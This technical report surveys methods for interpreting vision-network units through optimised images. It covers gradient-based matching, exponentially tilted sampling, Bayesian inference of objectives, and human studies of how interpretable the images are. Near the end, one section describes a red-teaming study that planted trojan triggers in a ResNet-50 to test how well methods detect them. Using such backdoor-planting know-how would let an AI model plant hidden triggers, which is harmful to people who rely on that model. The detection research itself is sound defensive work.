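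A linear example shows how the method can choose an entirely unrelated unit. Suppose that a unit in network A has weights s + a, where s is a pattern of length 1 that both networks learned and a is noise of length 1 found only in A. The matching unit in network B has weights s + b, where b is unrelated noise of the same length. If the image has a fixed length, the best image for A's unit points along s + a, which is 60° from the best image for B's. At A's best image, only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the image matters, and for B's matching unit this part has a length of 1.22. Now suppose B has another unit whose weights are a third as large and unrelated to s, a or b. Its gradient has a length of only 0.47, so the method chooses this unit, even though away from a maximum a gradient may be small simply because the unit is weak.

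Making the networks less sensitive to noise might help. In the same example, if both networks did not respond to the noise, a and b would be close to zero, the two best images would coincide, and the matching unit would have almost no leftover gradient. Reinbold proposes trying the method on robustly trained networks, which are less sensitive to small, high-frequency changes, but he had not done so by 2022. He also mentions student projects that added image priors and robustness to transformations, but his chapter on the method doesn't give their results.

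After the method failed with a second network, he and Westermann accepted that it was not applicable to real tasks and stopped trying to publish it. The 2020 paper never went through peer review. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication or developed the gradient method further, so the accuracy figures rest on one group's experiments with networks from the 2010s. The method also seems to be untested on vision transformers and sparse-autoencoder features.

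More recent work described as inversion mostly addresses activation inversion instead. *FeatInv* (2025), for example, trains a diffusion model to produce natural-looking images whose feature maps match given ones. It covers the convolutional networks ResNet50 and ConvNeXt and the transformer SwinV2.

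## Treating optimised images as samples from a probability distribution

The gradient method uses only the fact that the score is nearly flat at an optimised image. Comparing objectives by how likely they make an image requires a probability for every image a run might return. One way to get these probabilities is to treat the penalised score of a search as the logarithm of a probability density.

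### Penalties as prior probabilities

Let s(I) be the target's activation, whether the target is a unit, a weighted combination x·y(I) or a sparse-autoencoder feature. A penalised search maximises s(I) − λR(I), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Now define the density

π(I) ∝ exp(s(I) − λR(I)) = exp(s(I)) · exp(−λR(I)).

The exponential function is increasing, so the image with the highest penalised score is also the peak, or mode, of π. The factor exp(−λR(I)) acts as an image prior, which describes how probable each image is before considering the target.

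In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues translate several older methods in this way. A penalty on the squared length of the image corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on a uniform grey. A search without a penalty corresponds to a flat prior, under which noise is as probable as any photograph. Adding penalties in the score corresponds to multiplying priors, so Flovik, who penalised both the squared length and the total variation, in effect used the product of two priors. A constraint corresponds to a prior that gives some images zero probability. Yamauchi and colleagues write their search with a penalty term but carry it out with MACO, which rules out every image whose Fourier magnitudes differ from the fixed ones.

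The search depends only on the peak of π, so its result can't be used to tell apart distributions that share a peak. For example, multiplying s − λR by 10 leaves the peak in place but concentrates the probability around it. Zhou and colleagues point out that as this multiplier grows, the distribution shrinks to the single best image, and they therefore regard activation maximisation as an extreme case with no variety among images.

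The peak of a density also depends on the coordinates. Suppose an image is one pixel with brightness b between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to b, so the peak is at white (b = 1). If we describe the same pixel by the unbounded number z, with b = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), the density of z is proportional to b · b(1 − b), which peaks at b = 2/3, a light grey. Samples from the distribution look the same in either description. A search that adjusts z still moves towards white, because it maximises the penalised score, not the density of z.

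### Why the most probable image is not typical

In many dimensions, samples from a Gaussian distribution almost never lie near its peak, although most do in one dimension. Suppose each of the d numbers in an image follows an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 stands for mid-grey. The most probable image is uniformly grey. But the squared length ‖I‖² is a sum of d terms that average 1, so almost every sample has a length close to √d. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388, and the lengths typically vary by only about 1. Every sample looks like television static.

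The density at the grey image is about e^75,264 times the density at a typical sample. Samples still practically never come near the grey image, because far more images lie at a distance of 388 from it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the probability of a sample falling within half the typical distance is at most exp(−9d/64), which is about 10^(−9,193) for an image of this size.

Now add a linear unit with activation w·I, where w has length 1, and multiply the Gaussian density by exp(βw·I). Completing the square gives

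exp(βw·I − ½‖I‖²) ∝ exp(−½‖I − βw‖²),

so the new distribution is the old one shifted by βw. With β = 10, the mode is the image 10w, which displays the unit's weights and activates it at 10. The samples also have an average activation of 10, but each of them is 10w plus static of length 388, at an angle of about 88.5° to w. Nobody could recognise the weights in a single sample, although averaging thousands of samples would reveal them.

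In this example, the atypical image is more informative than a typical one, although Zhou and colleagues treat the gap between modes and samples as a defect of activation maximisation. Samples are useful only if the prior produces images that people can interpret, which the priors implied by simple penalties generally do not.

Adding a little randomness to an optimiser does not make it sample from the distribution. Zhou and colleagues show that an optimiser that usually ends within some distance r of the mode misses nearly all the probability mass unless r is comparable to the length of a typical sample. Near the end of a run, random transformations normally move the image much less than this.

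### The Plug and Play sampler

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, a paper first released in 2016, set out to draw samples instead. In the survey's notation, the joint probability of an image and a class c is

p(I, c) = p(I) p(c | I).

Here p(I) is an image prior and p(c | I) is the probability the classifier assigns to class c. Fixing c gives the target distribution p(I | c) ∝ p(I) p(c | I). An image is probable under this distribution if it is realistic and the classifier assigns a high probability to class c. For a unit in an inner layer, the probability comes from a softmax across the layer.

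The sampler starts from a random image and repeats the update

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ + ε₁ ∂log p(c | Iₜ)/∂I + ε₂ ∂log p(Iₜ)/∂I + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation ε₃. The ε₁ term raises the classifier's confidence, the ε₂ term makes the image more realistic, and the noise keeps the sampler moving between different images. Nguyen and colleagues describe older methods as special cases:

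| Method | ε₁ | ε₂ | ε₃ | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without a penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | Flat |
| Penalty on squared length | 1 | λ | 0 | Gaussian |
| Smoothing, jitter and similar remedies | above 0 | above 0 | 0 | Hand-designed |
| Search over a generator's code | 1 | 1 | 0 | Gaussian, with limits on the code |
| Plug and Play | above 0 | above 0 | above 0 | Learned |

Most of the older methods used the logit, so they fit the table only roughly. The activation term here is the gradient of the *logarithm* of the softmax probability:

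∂log p_c = ∂l_c − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂lⱼ,

where lⱼ is the logit of class j. The gradient of the probability itself has an extra factor p_c, which is tiny at the start of a search with many classes. The logarithm removes this factor, and Nguyen and colleagues found that it worked well.

Choosing the three step sizes separately changes the distribution that the sampler approaches. For small steps, the standard theory of this kind of sampler, called Langevin sampling, gives

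p(I)^(2ε₂/ε₃²) · p(c | I)^(2ε₁/ε₃²).

Both exponents equal 1, as the target requires, only if ε₁ = ε₂ = ε₃²/2. Halving the noise scale ε₃ quadruples both exponents, which concentrates the samples around the peaks. With no noise, the sampler becomes an ordinary search.

Larger steps introduce another error. An exact version of the algorithm would accept or reject each proposed step at random, with probabilities that correct for the step size, but the Plug and Play sampler omits this correction. For a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance 1, a step size of 0.5 without the correction gives samples with a variance of 1.33, and a step size of 0.1 gives 1.05.

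The sampler adjusts the code h of an image generator instead of the pixels, because small random steps among pixels rarely lead from one realistic image to another. Its prior on codes comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input. The change this network makes to a code points approximately along the gradient of log p(h), so the sampler can use it as the ε₂ term without computing p(h). According to the survey, searching over codes without this prior or the noise gave images much like the nine photographs that activated a unit most, while the sampler gave more varied ones.

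A generator can hide what a network has learned, but Nguyen and colleagues report two cases in which it did not. They trained a classifier on photographs with swapped colour channels, and the optimised images showed the swapped colours. For a captioning network, they searched for images that would produce a caption about a bird sitting on a branch, and got branches without birds. The network's caption for a real photograph also still mentioned the bird after they had edited the bird out. These are only two cases, but in both the generator could easily have produced the more natural picture.

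### The closest distribution to natural images

The Plug and Play target requires a probability p(c | I), which a sparse-autoencoder feature does not supply. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues derived a target distribution from the activation alone. Let p be the distribution of natural images, and suppose we want a distribution q whose average activation is at least m. Many distributions satisfy this requirement, including one that always returns the same adversarial image. Zhou and colleagues choose the one closest to p, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

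KL(q‖p) = E_q[log(q(I)/p(I))],

where E_q means the average over images drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The solution is

q_β(I) = p(I) exp(βs(I)) / Z(β), with Z(β) = E_p[exp(βs(I))].

The normalising constant Z(β) makes the probabilities add up to one. This *exponentially tilted* distribution multiplies the probability of each natural image by a factor that grows with its activation, so two images with the same activation keep the relative probability they had in nature.

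To see why this is the solution, take logarithms of the formula for q_β and substitute them into the divergence. For any distribution q,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βE_q[s] − log Z(β).

Choose β so that q_β has an average activation of exactly m. Every permitted q has an average of at least m, so

KL(q‖p) ≥ KL(q‖q_β) + βm − log Z(β) = KL(q‖q_β) + KL(q_β‖p).

The term KL(q‖q_β) is zero only when q = q_β, so every other permitted distribution is further from p. If natural images already reach the required average, β = 0 and the answer is p itself.

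In principle, the right value of β is easy to find by bisection, because the average activation under q_β never decreases as β increases. The average activation is the derivative of log Z(β), and its own derivative with respect to β is the variance of the activation, which is never negative.

### Tilting compared with a threshold

Picking the photographs that activate a feature most amounts to keeping only the natural images with s(I) above some threshold. Suppose the activations of natural images follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A threshold of 2 keeps 2.3% of the images, and their average activation is 2.37. Tilting with β = 2.37 gives the same average by shifting the whole distribution of activations up by 2.37.

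| | Threshold at 2 | Tilted, β = 2.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Divergence from natural images | 3.78 | 2.82 |
| Images with activation below 2 | None | 35% |
| Of the images above 2, share below 2.1 | 21% | 6% |

Many of the images that the threshold selects only just pass it. Zhou and colleagues call this boundary bias and prove that, above any given threshold, tilting never increases it. They also prove that the tilted distribution is at least as close to p as the thresholded one with the same average. This follows from the definition of q_β as the closest to p among candidates that include the thresholded distribution. Someone who needs every image to activate the feature strongly still has a reason to prefer the threshold.

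Their third objection is that a tiny change in the threshold can make the divergence between the old and new distributions infinite, but this happens in only one direction. If the threshold rises from 2 to 2.1, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one is just 0.24. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images, is a fairer measure because it is always between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues show that, in the Gaussian case, a small increase in the required average still changes the thresholded distribution more than the tilted one by this measure.

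They checked these predictions with points in a plane instead of images. The "natural" distribution consisted of four round Gaussian clusters centred at (±2, ±2). The score was 0 for points in the direction of one cluster and rose to 8 in the opposite direction. For each required average, they compared a threshold with a tilt:

| Required average | Method | Total variation from p | Total variation when the average rises by 0.08 |
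|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Threshold | 0.203 | 0.017 |
| 5 | Tilted | 0.150 | 0.013 |
| 6 | Threshold | 0.418 | 0.032 |
| 6 | Tilted | 0.314 | 0.015 |
| 7 | Threshold | 0.620 | 0.035 |
| 7 | Tilted | 0.510 | 0.019 |

A second test in the same plane compared ways of producing the points. Points sampled from the tilted distribution stayed closest to p, while those from a penalised search ended far from it. The test is weak evidence about penalties in general, because this penalty only rewarded a high vertical coordinate and was unrelated to p, whereas the sampler used the exact gradient of the log density.

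### Experiments on DINOv3

For real images, Zhou and colleagues approximate p with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At every denoising step, their sampler, EnergyDPS, estimates the finished image and computes the feature's activation for that estimate. It then moves the noisy image along the gradient of this activation.

This step is an approximation. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to become either of two photographs, with activations 0 and 4. With β = 1, an exact sampler would follow the gradient of the logarithm of the average of e⁰ and e⁴. The logarithm is about 3.3 here. In place of this logarithm, EnergyDPS uses the activation of a single estimate, perhaps a blurred average of the two photographs, to which the feature may not respond at all. The program also switches the guidance off when the activation exceeds a cap, so the samples would not follow exp(βs) exactly even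 if the estimates were perfect.

The target features came from a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3, an image network from 2025. To extract them, Zhou and colleagues trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, that kept the 64 largest features at each position. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO and with DiffExplainer, which optimises the text prompt of an image generator. They tuned each method to reach about the same activation on 100 randomly chosen features. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The ratings measure how clearly four images share a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4.

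| | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 16.5 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| QualiCLIP | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| NRQM | 4.49 | 6.75 | 6.78 |
| Human rating, as published | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.92 |
| Rating by GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Rating by Gemini | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |
| Seconds per image | 48 | 217 | 96 |

The raters did not know which method had produced which images. Only four of the raters were human, and their scores varied widely. One gave MACO 2.77 and EnergyDPS 2.90, while another gave them 1.02 and 3.57. The published human averages match the scores of the first three raters only. With all four included, the averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88, and EnergyDPS still has the highest, at 2.88.

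The MACO baseline is also doubtful. In their appendix, Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a search that adjusts pixels directly. The published MACO adjusts only Fourier phases, so the comparison may not apply to it.

The quality measures seem to reflect the diffusion model at least as much as the feature. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet model with one trained only on faces, the QualiCLIP score fell to 0.48 and the NRQM score to 6.74. Both were still higher than MACO's, although a face model can hardly be a good prior for features that respond to candles or mesh. In a later layer of DINOv3, EnergyDPS and MACO scored almost the same on QualiCLIP (0.428 and 0.427).

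A more persuasive result concerns a single feature that seemed to respond to tennis. Samples with low activation showed green surfaces and court lines, often without a ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared in every image, while the surroundings varied more. An image with the highest activation would have suggested that the feature detected only balls, hiding its response to courts. This is one example, chosen as an illustration.

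Very different images can activate a feature equally. For another feature, Zhou and colleagues added a second term to the exponent to reward agreement with a text prompt about a great white shark. As they increased the weight on the prompt, the content of the images changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Mathematically, the added term is a different prior. Zhou and colleagues accept that even a good prior for natural images can hide unnatural evidence that the network uses.

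### Inferring the feature from an image

Zhou and colleagues use the tilted distribution to generate images for a known feature. Applying Bayes' rule to the same distribution gives a way to infer an unknown feature from an image. The derivation below is original to this report.

Suppose someone draws an image I from the tilted distribution of one of several features, and the strength β and the prior p are known. Under feature i, the likelihood is

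q_i(I) = p(I) exp(βs_i(I)) / Z_i.

For two features that are equally probable beforehand, the ratio of their probabilities given the image is q_i(I)/q_j(I). The factor p(I) appears in both likelihoods and cancels, which leaves

log odds = β(s_i(I) − s_j(I)) − (log Z_i − log Z_j).

If the features are not equally probable beforehand, one adds the logarithm of their prior odds. With many candidates, the probability of each is proportional to exp(βs_i(I))/Z_i.

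The activations alone are therefore not enough to infer the objective. Suppose β = 1 and the image activates both features equally, with log Z_i = 4 and log Z_j = 2. The log odds are −2, so the probability that feature i was the objective is 1/(1 + e²), or about 12%. The constant Z_i is large if natural images often activate feature i strongly, and most samples for feature i would then be other images.

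An objective x can replace the single feature, with s(I) = x·y(I). The likelihood then depends on the image only through its feature response y(I) and does not involve the Jacobian. Adding a null direction to x changes s(I) and (log Z)/β by the same constant, so the likelihood stays the same. Doubling x has the same effect as doubling β, so it does change the likelihood. A large enough set of samples therefore contains information about the scale of an objective, whereas an image from an unpenalised search contains none.

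### The stripes and the crosses

Reinbold and Westermann assigned their striped image to the stripe detector alone, because crosses would activate the cross detector more. The formula gives a similar answer, though it depends on how common crosses are. Suppose there are three kinds of natural image:

| Kind of image | Share of natural images | Stripe detector | Cross detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pattern | 90% | 0 | 0 |
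| Stripes | 8% | 4 | 4 |
| Crosses | 2% | 2 | 8 |

With β = 1, the normalising constants are

Z_stripe = 0.90 + 0.08e⁴ + 0.02e² ≈ 5.4,

Z_cross = 0.90 + 0.08e⁴ + 0.02e⁸ ≈ 64.9.

The two activations are equal for a striped image, so the odds are 64.9 to 5.4 in favour of the stripe detector, which is a probability of 92%. A sampler for the cross detector would return crosses 92% of the time and stripes 7%.

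If only one natural image in 10,000 contained crosses, and the other shares hardly changed, the probability would fall to 51%. At this strength, a sampler for the cross detector would rarely find a cross and would also mostly return stripes. Raising β to 3 restores the probability to 99.5%, because the rare crosses then contribute most of Z_cross. For very large β, the formula compares how far each detector's activation is below its maximum, which is 0 for the stripe detector and 4 for the cross detector. Reinbold and Westermann's argument is therefore the limiting case, in which the frequency of each pattern no longer matters.

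Evidence from independent samples adds up. For images I₁, …, I_N drawn for the same unknown feature, the log odds are

β Σₙ (s_i(Iₙ) − s_j(Iₙ)) − N (log Z_i − log Z_j),

plus the logarithm of the prior odds, which counts only once. In the original example, with crosses at 2%, each sample for the stripe detector adds about 2.3 on average, so three samples typically give odds of about 1,000 to 1. Errors in log Z add up in the same way. If the estimated difference between the two constants is wrong by 0.5, the log odds after 20 samples are wrong by 10. The samples also have to be independent, which successive images from a single run of the Plug and Play sampler are not.

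### Why the normalising constant is hard to compute

Z_i is an average over all natural images, but very rare images can account for most of it. If the activations are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 5, half of Z_i comes from images with activations above 5. A random sample of a million photographs has less than a one-in-three chance of containing such an image, so an average over the sample will usually be far too low. Real features can be more extreme. For one DINOv3 feature, Zhou and colleagues measured an average activation of 0.001 without guidance and 16 with strong guidance. With β = 1, a single image with an activation of 16 contributes as much to the average as nearly nine million images with an activation of zero.

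A better method is to run the sampler at a series of increasing strengths β, measure the average activation at each, and take the area under the curve. This gives log Z because its derivative with respect to β is the average activation and it is zero at β = 0. At 96 seconds per image, 100 images at each of ten strengths would take about 27 hours for one feature on the graphics processor that Zhou and colleagues used. The sampler would still limit the estimate's accuracy, since EnergyDPS is approximate. The estimate would also depend on the diffusion model, because the prior cancels from the likelihood of the image but not from Z.

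### Why ordinary optimised images do not fit

The formula gives a probability for any image, but applying it to images from ordinary activation maximisation is not justified. For example, for the linear unit with a Gaussian prior and β = 10, samples have activations of about 10, with a standard deviation of 1. A search limited to images of the same length as the samples, 388, would instead return 388w, which has an activation of 388.

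Optimisation and sampling also differ in how likely they are to reach a particular peak. In the earlier example with two peaks, raising the lower one from 5 to 5.9 did not change how often optimisation runs ended there. In a tilted distribution with β = 1, the same change would make images at that peak about 2.5 times as probable relative to other images.

These differences can make the formula assign a high probability to the wrong target. Suppose an image optimised for the "hartebeest" output produces a value of 10 there and 13 on the similar "impala" output, with β = 1 and equal normalising constants. The formula then gives the true target a probability of 5%. If nine runs all ended at this same peak, adding up their evidence would give odds of about 500 billion to one against the true target.

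## Identifying the objective by comparing and classifying images

In the last example, the image optimised for "hartebeest" gave 10 on the hartebeest output and 13 on the impala output, so picking the output with the highest value would give the wrong answer. Comparing the image with other optimised images can avoid this mistake. Suppose someone runs the search for both classes, and the hartebeest image gives 10 for hartebeest and 13 for impala, while the impala image gives 6 and 15. An unknown image with values near 10 and 13 then matches the hartebeest image, even though its impala value is higher.

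Matching of this kind does not require a gradient or a probability model. Other methods show optimised images to a person or another model, the judge, and ask what the images reveal. They involve three tasks:

| Task | What the judge sees | Possible answers | Chance of guessing correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | An optimised image, and others with known objectives | One of n candidate objectives | 1/n |
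| Predicting | Visualisations of a unit, and two new photographs | Either photograph | 50% |
| Naming | A visualisation | A word, freely chosen or from a list of n | 1/n with a list, no fixed value without one |

Success at one task does not imply success at another. For example, the objectives (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are 53° apart, but both score a photograph with feature responses (5, 4) above one with responses (0, 1). The first objective scores them 5 and 0, and the second scores them 6.2 and 0.8, so someone who picks the first photograph is right under both. A name is also much less specific than an objective, since "stripes" could fit dozens of units in a layer. Conversely, the gradient method might put nearly all the weight on unit 237 without anyone knowing what that unit responds to.

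### Matching an image with known visualisations

A library of optimised images is practical to build for single units. Reinbold and Westermann needed 17.3 seconds per image for GoogLeNet. At that rate, one image for each of the layer's 512 channels would take about two and a half hours. A unit can have several local maxima, so the library should include images from several runs per unit, all with the same settings as the search that produced the unknown image.

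Searching a library is infeasible for mixtures of units, because the library would need more than 10^388 entries to include a candidate within 10° of every possible objective for 512 units. The gradient method does not need a library.

Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, use optimised images to compare units with one another. They measure how strongly units respond to each other's optimised images and look for outliers, units that behave unlike the rest. A made-up example with three units shows how such a comparison can work:

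| | Image for stripe unit | Image for grid unit | Image for text unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe unit's activation | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Grid unit's activation | 7 | 10 | 1 |
| Text unit's activation | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Each row describes one unit. A simple distance between two units is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their rows, which ignores differences in overall activation strength. The text unit is the outlier, at 0.94 from the stripe unit and 0.84 from the grid unit, while the stripe and grid units are 0.04 apart.

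An outlier might be a unit that learned a misleading cue, such as a watermark that appears on many photographs of one class, or a unit for which the search got stuck and returned noise. The comparison can't distinguish these cases, so someone still has to look at the images. A small distance is also ambiguous, because two units can respond alike to a few extreme images and differently to ordinary photographs.

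Clustering sorts images into groups without labels. A common algorithm, k-means, represents each image as a list of numbers, such as its activations in some layer. It then places k centres among these lists, assigns each image to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Görgün and colleagues used k-means on 1,000 image patches to separate the things a single channel responds to, then produced a visualisation for each. One channel of ResNet-50 responded to burritos and dogs' bodies, and another to abacuses and bell peppers, so no single name would be correct for either channel.

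Dennis Grinwald, who co-wrote DORA, and other colleagues clustered visualisations across networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network. Such a network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so each sample is a slightly different network. If the visualisations of one class fall into separate clusters, the sampled networks may represent that class in several ways. However, random starting images can also produce separate clusters, so one would need repeated runs on a single sampled network to see how much of the variation comes from the weights. Clustering has no correct answer to guess, so it has no chance level.

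### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit more

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) reports the first test of whether people can use optimised images to predict activations inside a network. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more. To make the task as easy as possible, one photograph came from each extreme of the channel's activation range.

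In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 ± 4% of the time with optimised images and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, they were close to chance. When they answered correctly, participants were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number and type of reference images:

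| Reference images | Optimised | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 64 ± 5% | 73 ± 4% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 72 ± 4% | 91 ± 3% |

The second row shows an experiment with the same set-up as the first. The score for photographs hardly changed, but the score for optimised images was ten points lower, so 82% may be too high. Experts did no better than other people. Channels the researchers picked because their visualisations were easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

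Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the questions also use photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want explanations of how networks treat natural inputs. That justifies the comparison as a practical test, but it doesn't establish that photographs isolate the relevant feature better, because participants can also match them by background or general appearance. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not explain how they had done it.

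### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim that optimised images show what causes a unit's activation more precisely than photographs do. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square to minimise the activation in one copy and maximise it in the other. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, someone who knows that the channel responds to birds should pick the copy in which the bird is visible.

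The experiment involved 323 crowd workers and two of the researchers. The main comparison used 50 crowd workers for each type of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60 ± 3% |
| Optimised images | 67 ± 4% |
| Photographs, photographs with all but one patch blurred, or a mixture of photographs and optimised images | 66–67% |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for optimised images. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others, so the optimised images did not provide the causal information that was supposed to distinguish them from photographs.

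A baseline of 60% is better than the 50% expected from random guessing, because people can do fairly well without knowing anything about the channel. They can assume that a covered object usually matters more than covered sky. Always choosing the copy with the main object visible gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied area. Optimised images therefore added about seven points to what people could already guess, and about four to what either rule achieved.

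The two researchers who took the test scored only 1–6 points higher than the crowd workers, so the low scores were probably not due to a lack of effort or understanding. The task has limits, since a square of fixed size may cover only part of the feature or include other things. Participants tended to do better when the two copies differed more in activation.

Fel and colleagues used the same task for their comparison of MACO with the earlier Fourier method. Görgün and colleagues also followed this protocol when they tested VITAL with 42 participants:

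| Method | Class outputs of ResNet-50 | Inner units of ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier | 90.5% | 87.3% |

DeepInversion is another method that uses activation statistics, and it can visualise only classes. Participants were also most confident with VITAL.

The study covered only four classes and nine inner units. The percentages for classes are consistent with 42 answers per method. If so, VITAL and MACO differ by only three wrong answers, and even a perfect score is compatible with a true error rate of about 7%. The Fourier images also scored 20 points higher here than optimised images did in 2021, which suggests that these questions were easier. There was no control group, so we don't know how many questions people would have answered correctly without a visualisation.

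### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran the task with two uncovered photographs again on a much larger scale. They tested 767 units from nine networks, with thirty people judging each unit. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 crowd workers, and about 76,000 of those answers passed their quality checks.

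With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for all the networks, and optimised images were always less helpful. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most modern designs did worse. Optimised images worked significantly better for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, which would be expected if such training removes some of the noisy directions a search can exploit. Photographs were still far more helpful for that network.

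Researchers had developed the search settings mainly on GoogLeNet, which could have biased the comparison. To reduce this risk, Zimmermann and colleagues stopped each search at a target activation set relative to the unit's own range and adjusted the strength of the diversity term automatically. Vision transformers had no generally accepted visualisation method at the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues decided against the available one because they found one of its steps hard to justify.

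They then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained on 400 million captioned images, by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These photographs still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of others do, but participants who saw optimised images were now close to chance. Accuracy with photographs as references also fell sharply.

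The harder questions would be unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to another just below. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group of extreme images. This makes such a split less likely, though a smooth distribution can still contain several kinds of image. For these two networks, optimised images told people almost nothing about how a unit responds to photographs that are only slightly less extreme, which is a practical counterpart to the theorems on predicting a unit from its extremes.

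### Putting a name to the image

In the choice tests, a participant could succeed by matching colours or textures without being able to describe the unit. A separate study of VITAL also asked its 58 volunteers to name what they saw. They first rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture fitted a given class name. They also rated how well a picture for an inner unit fitted the photographs that activate that unit most. Finally, they described nine class visualisations in their own words, and a language model measured how close each description was in meaning to the true class name.

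VITAL did best in all three parts. For free descriptions, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of DeepInversion or MACO. Its least recognisable pictures, at the 5th percentile, scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others. The ratings for inner units are weaker evidence, because VITAL makes its pictures resemble the most activating photographs, and participants judged them against photographs of that kind.

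A program can also name the target class by running the optimised image through the network under study and choosing the largest of its 1,000 outputs. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. Classifying images optimised with MACO this way identified the target class 66% of the time on ConvNeXt, but only 9% of the time on DenseNet121. ResNet-50 classified a MACO image for "Maltese dog" as "silky terrier", with "coral reef" in second place.

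CLIP can also classify the pictures using the same 1,000 names, and its results can differ from ResNet-50's. When Görgün and colleagues added 20 photographs of other classes to VITAL's reference images, ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the resulting pictures to the intended class, but the share CLIP recognised fell from 67% to 47%. ResNet-50's classification shows that a picture contains enough to produce the right output, while CLIP's shows that it looks like the named object. Neither classification would show whether the search had targeted the class output alone or a mixture of outputs in which that class was the strongest.

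### Finding a planted trigger

For most units, nobody knows the right name, so a convincing description may be wrong. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, avoided this problem by planting the answer. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on data that included altered or mislabelled images, so that it learned 12 trojans, each linking a trigger to an unrelated class:

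| Type of trigger | Example | How often the four triggers of this type worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley face → "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar pattern → "vizsla", a dog breed | 82–100% |
| Object naturally present in the image | Fork → "cicada" | 31–43% |

The judge sees images synthesised for the affected class and tries to identify the trigger. Guessing from a list of all 12 triggers would succeed about 8% of the time. Because the judge already knows the objective, which is the output for "bullfrog" or "cicada", a correct answer shows that the images revealed one cause of a high output, but not that anyone could identify that output from the images.

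The researchers compared seven existing methods. Four were versions of activation maximisation. These targeted either the class output or ten units in the layer before it, and represented the image with either Fourier coefficients or a small network that computes a colour for each position. To choose the ten units, the researchers doubled each unit's activation and kept those that raised the class output most. For every method, they produced 100 images and used the 10 that best met its objective.

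Of the existing methods, robust feature-level adversaries helped most on average over the 12 trojans, ahead of all four versions of activation maximisation. This method adjusts the internal values of an image generator to produce a patch that makes the network predict the target class when pasted into many different photographs. Casper and colleagues saw much room for improvement in all these methods. They developed two variants of the best method, one of which searches for revealing combinations of natural images instead of synthesising new features.

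The test puts ordinary activation maximisation at some disadvantage. Four of the triggers worked only in photographs of a particular class. For example, a green star caused the prediction "orangutan" only on pictures of wallets. The patch methods could start from photographs of wallets, while activation maximisation starting from noise would have to produce both the wallet and the star. A picture of an orangutan would also raise the output, but it would fail the test despite being a correct visualisation of the class.

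Success at finding trojans may not carry over to ordinary errors either, because trojans tend to be unusually strong associations and a method that finds them could miss weaker ones. The natural objects are probably the most realistic triggers, but they worked less than half the time, so the network had learned a weaker link for the search to find.

### A language model as the judge

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers from people and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with people.

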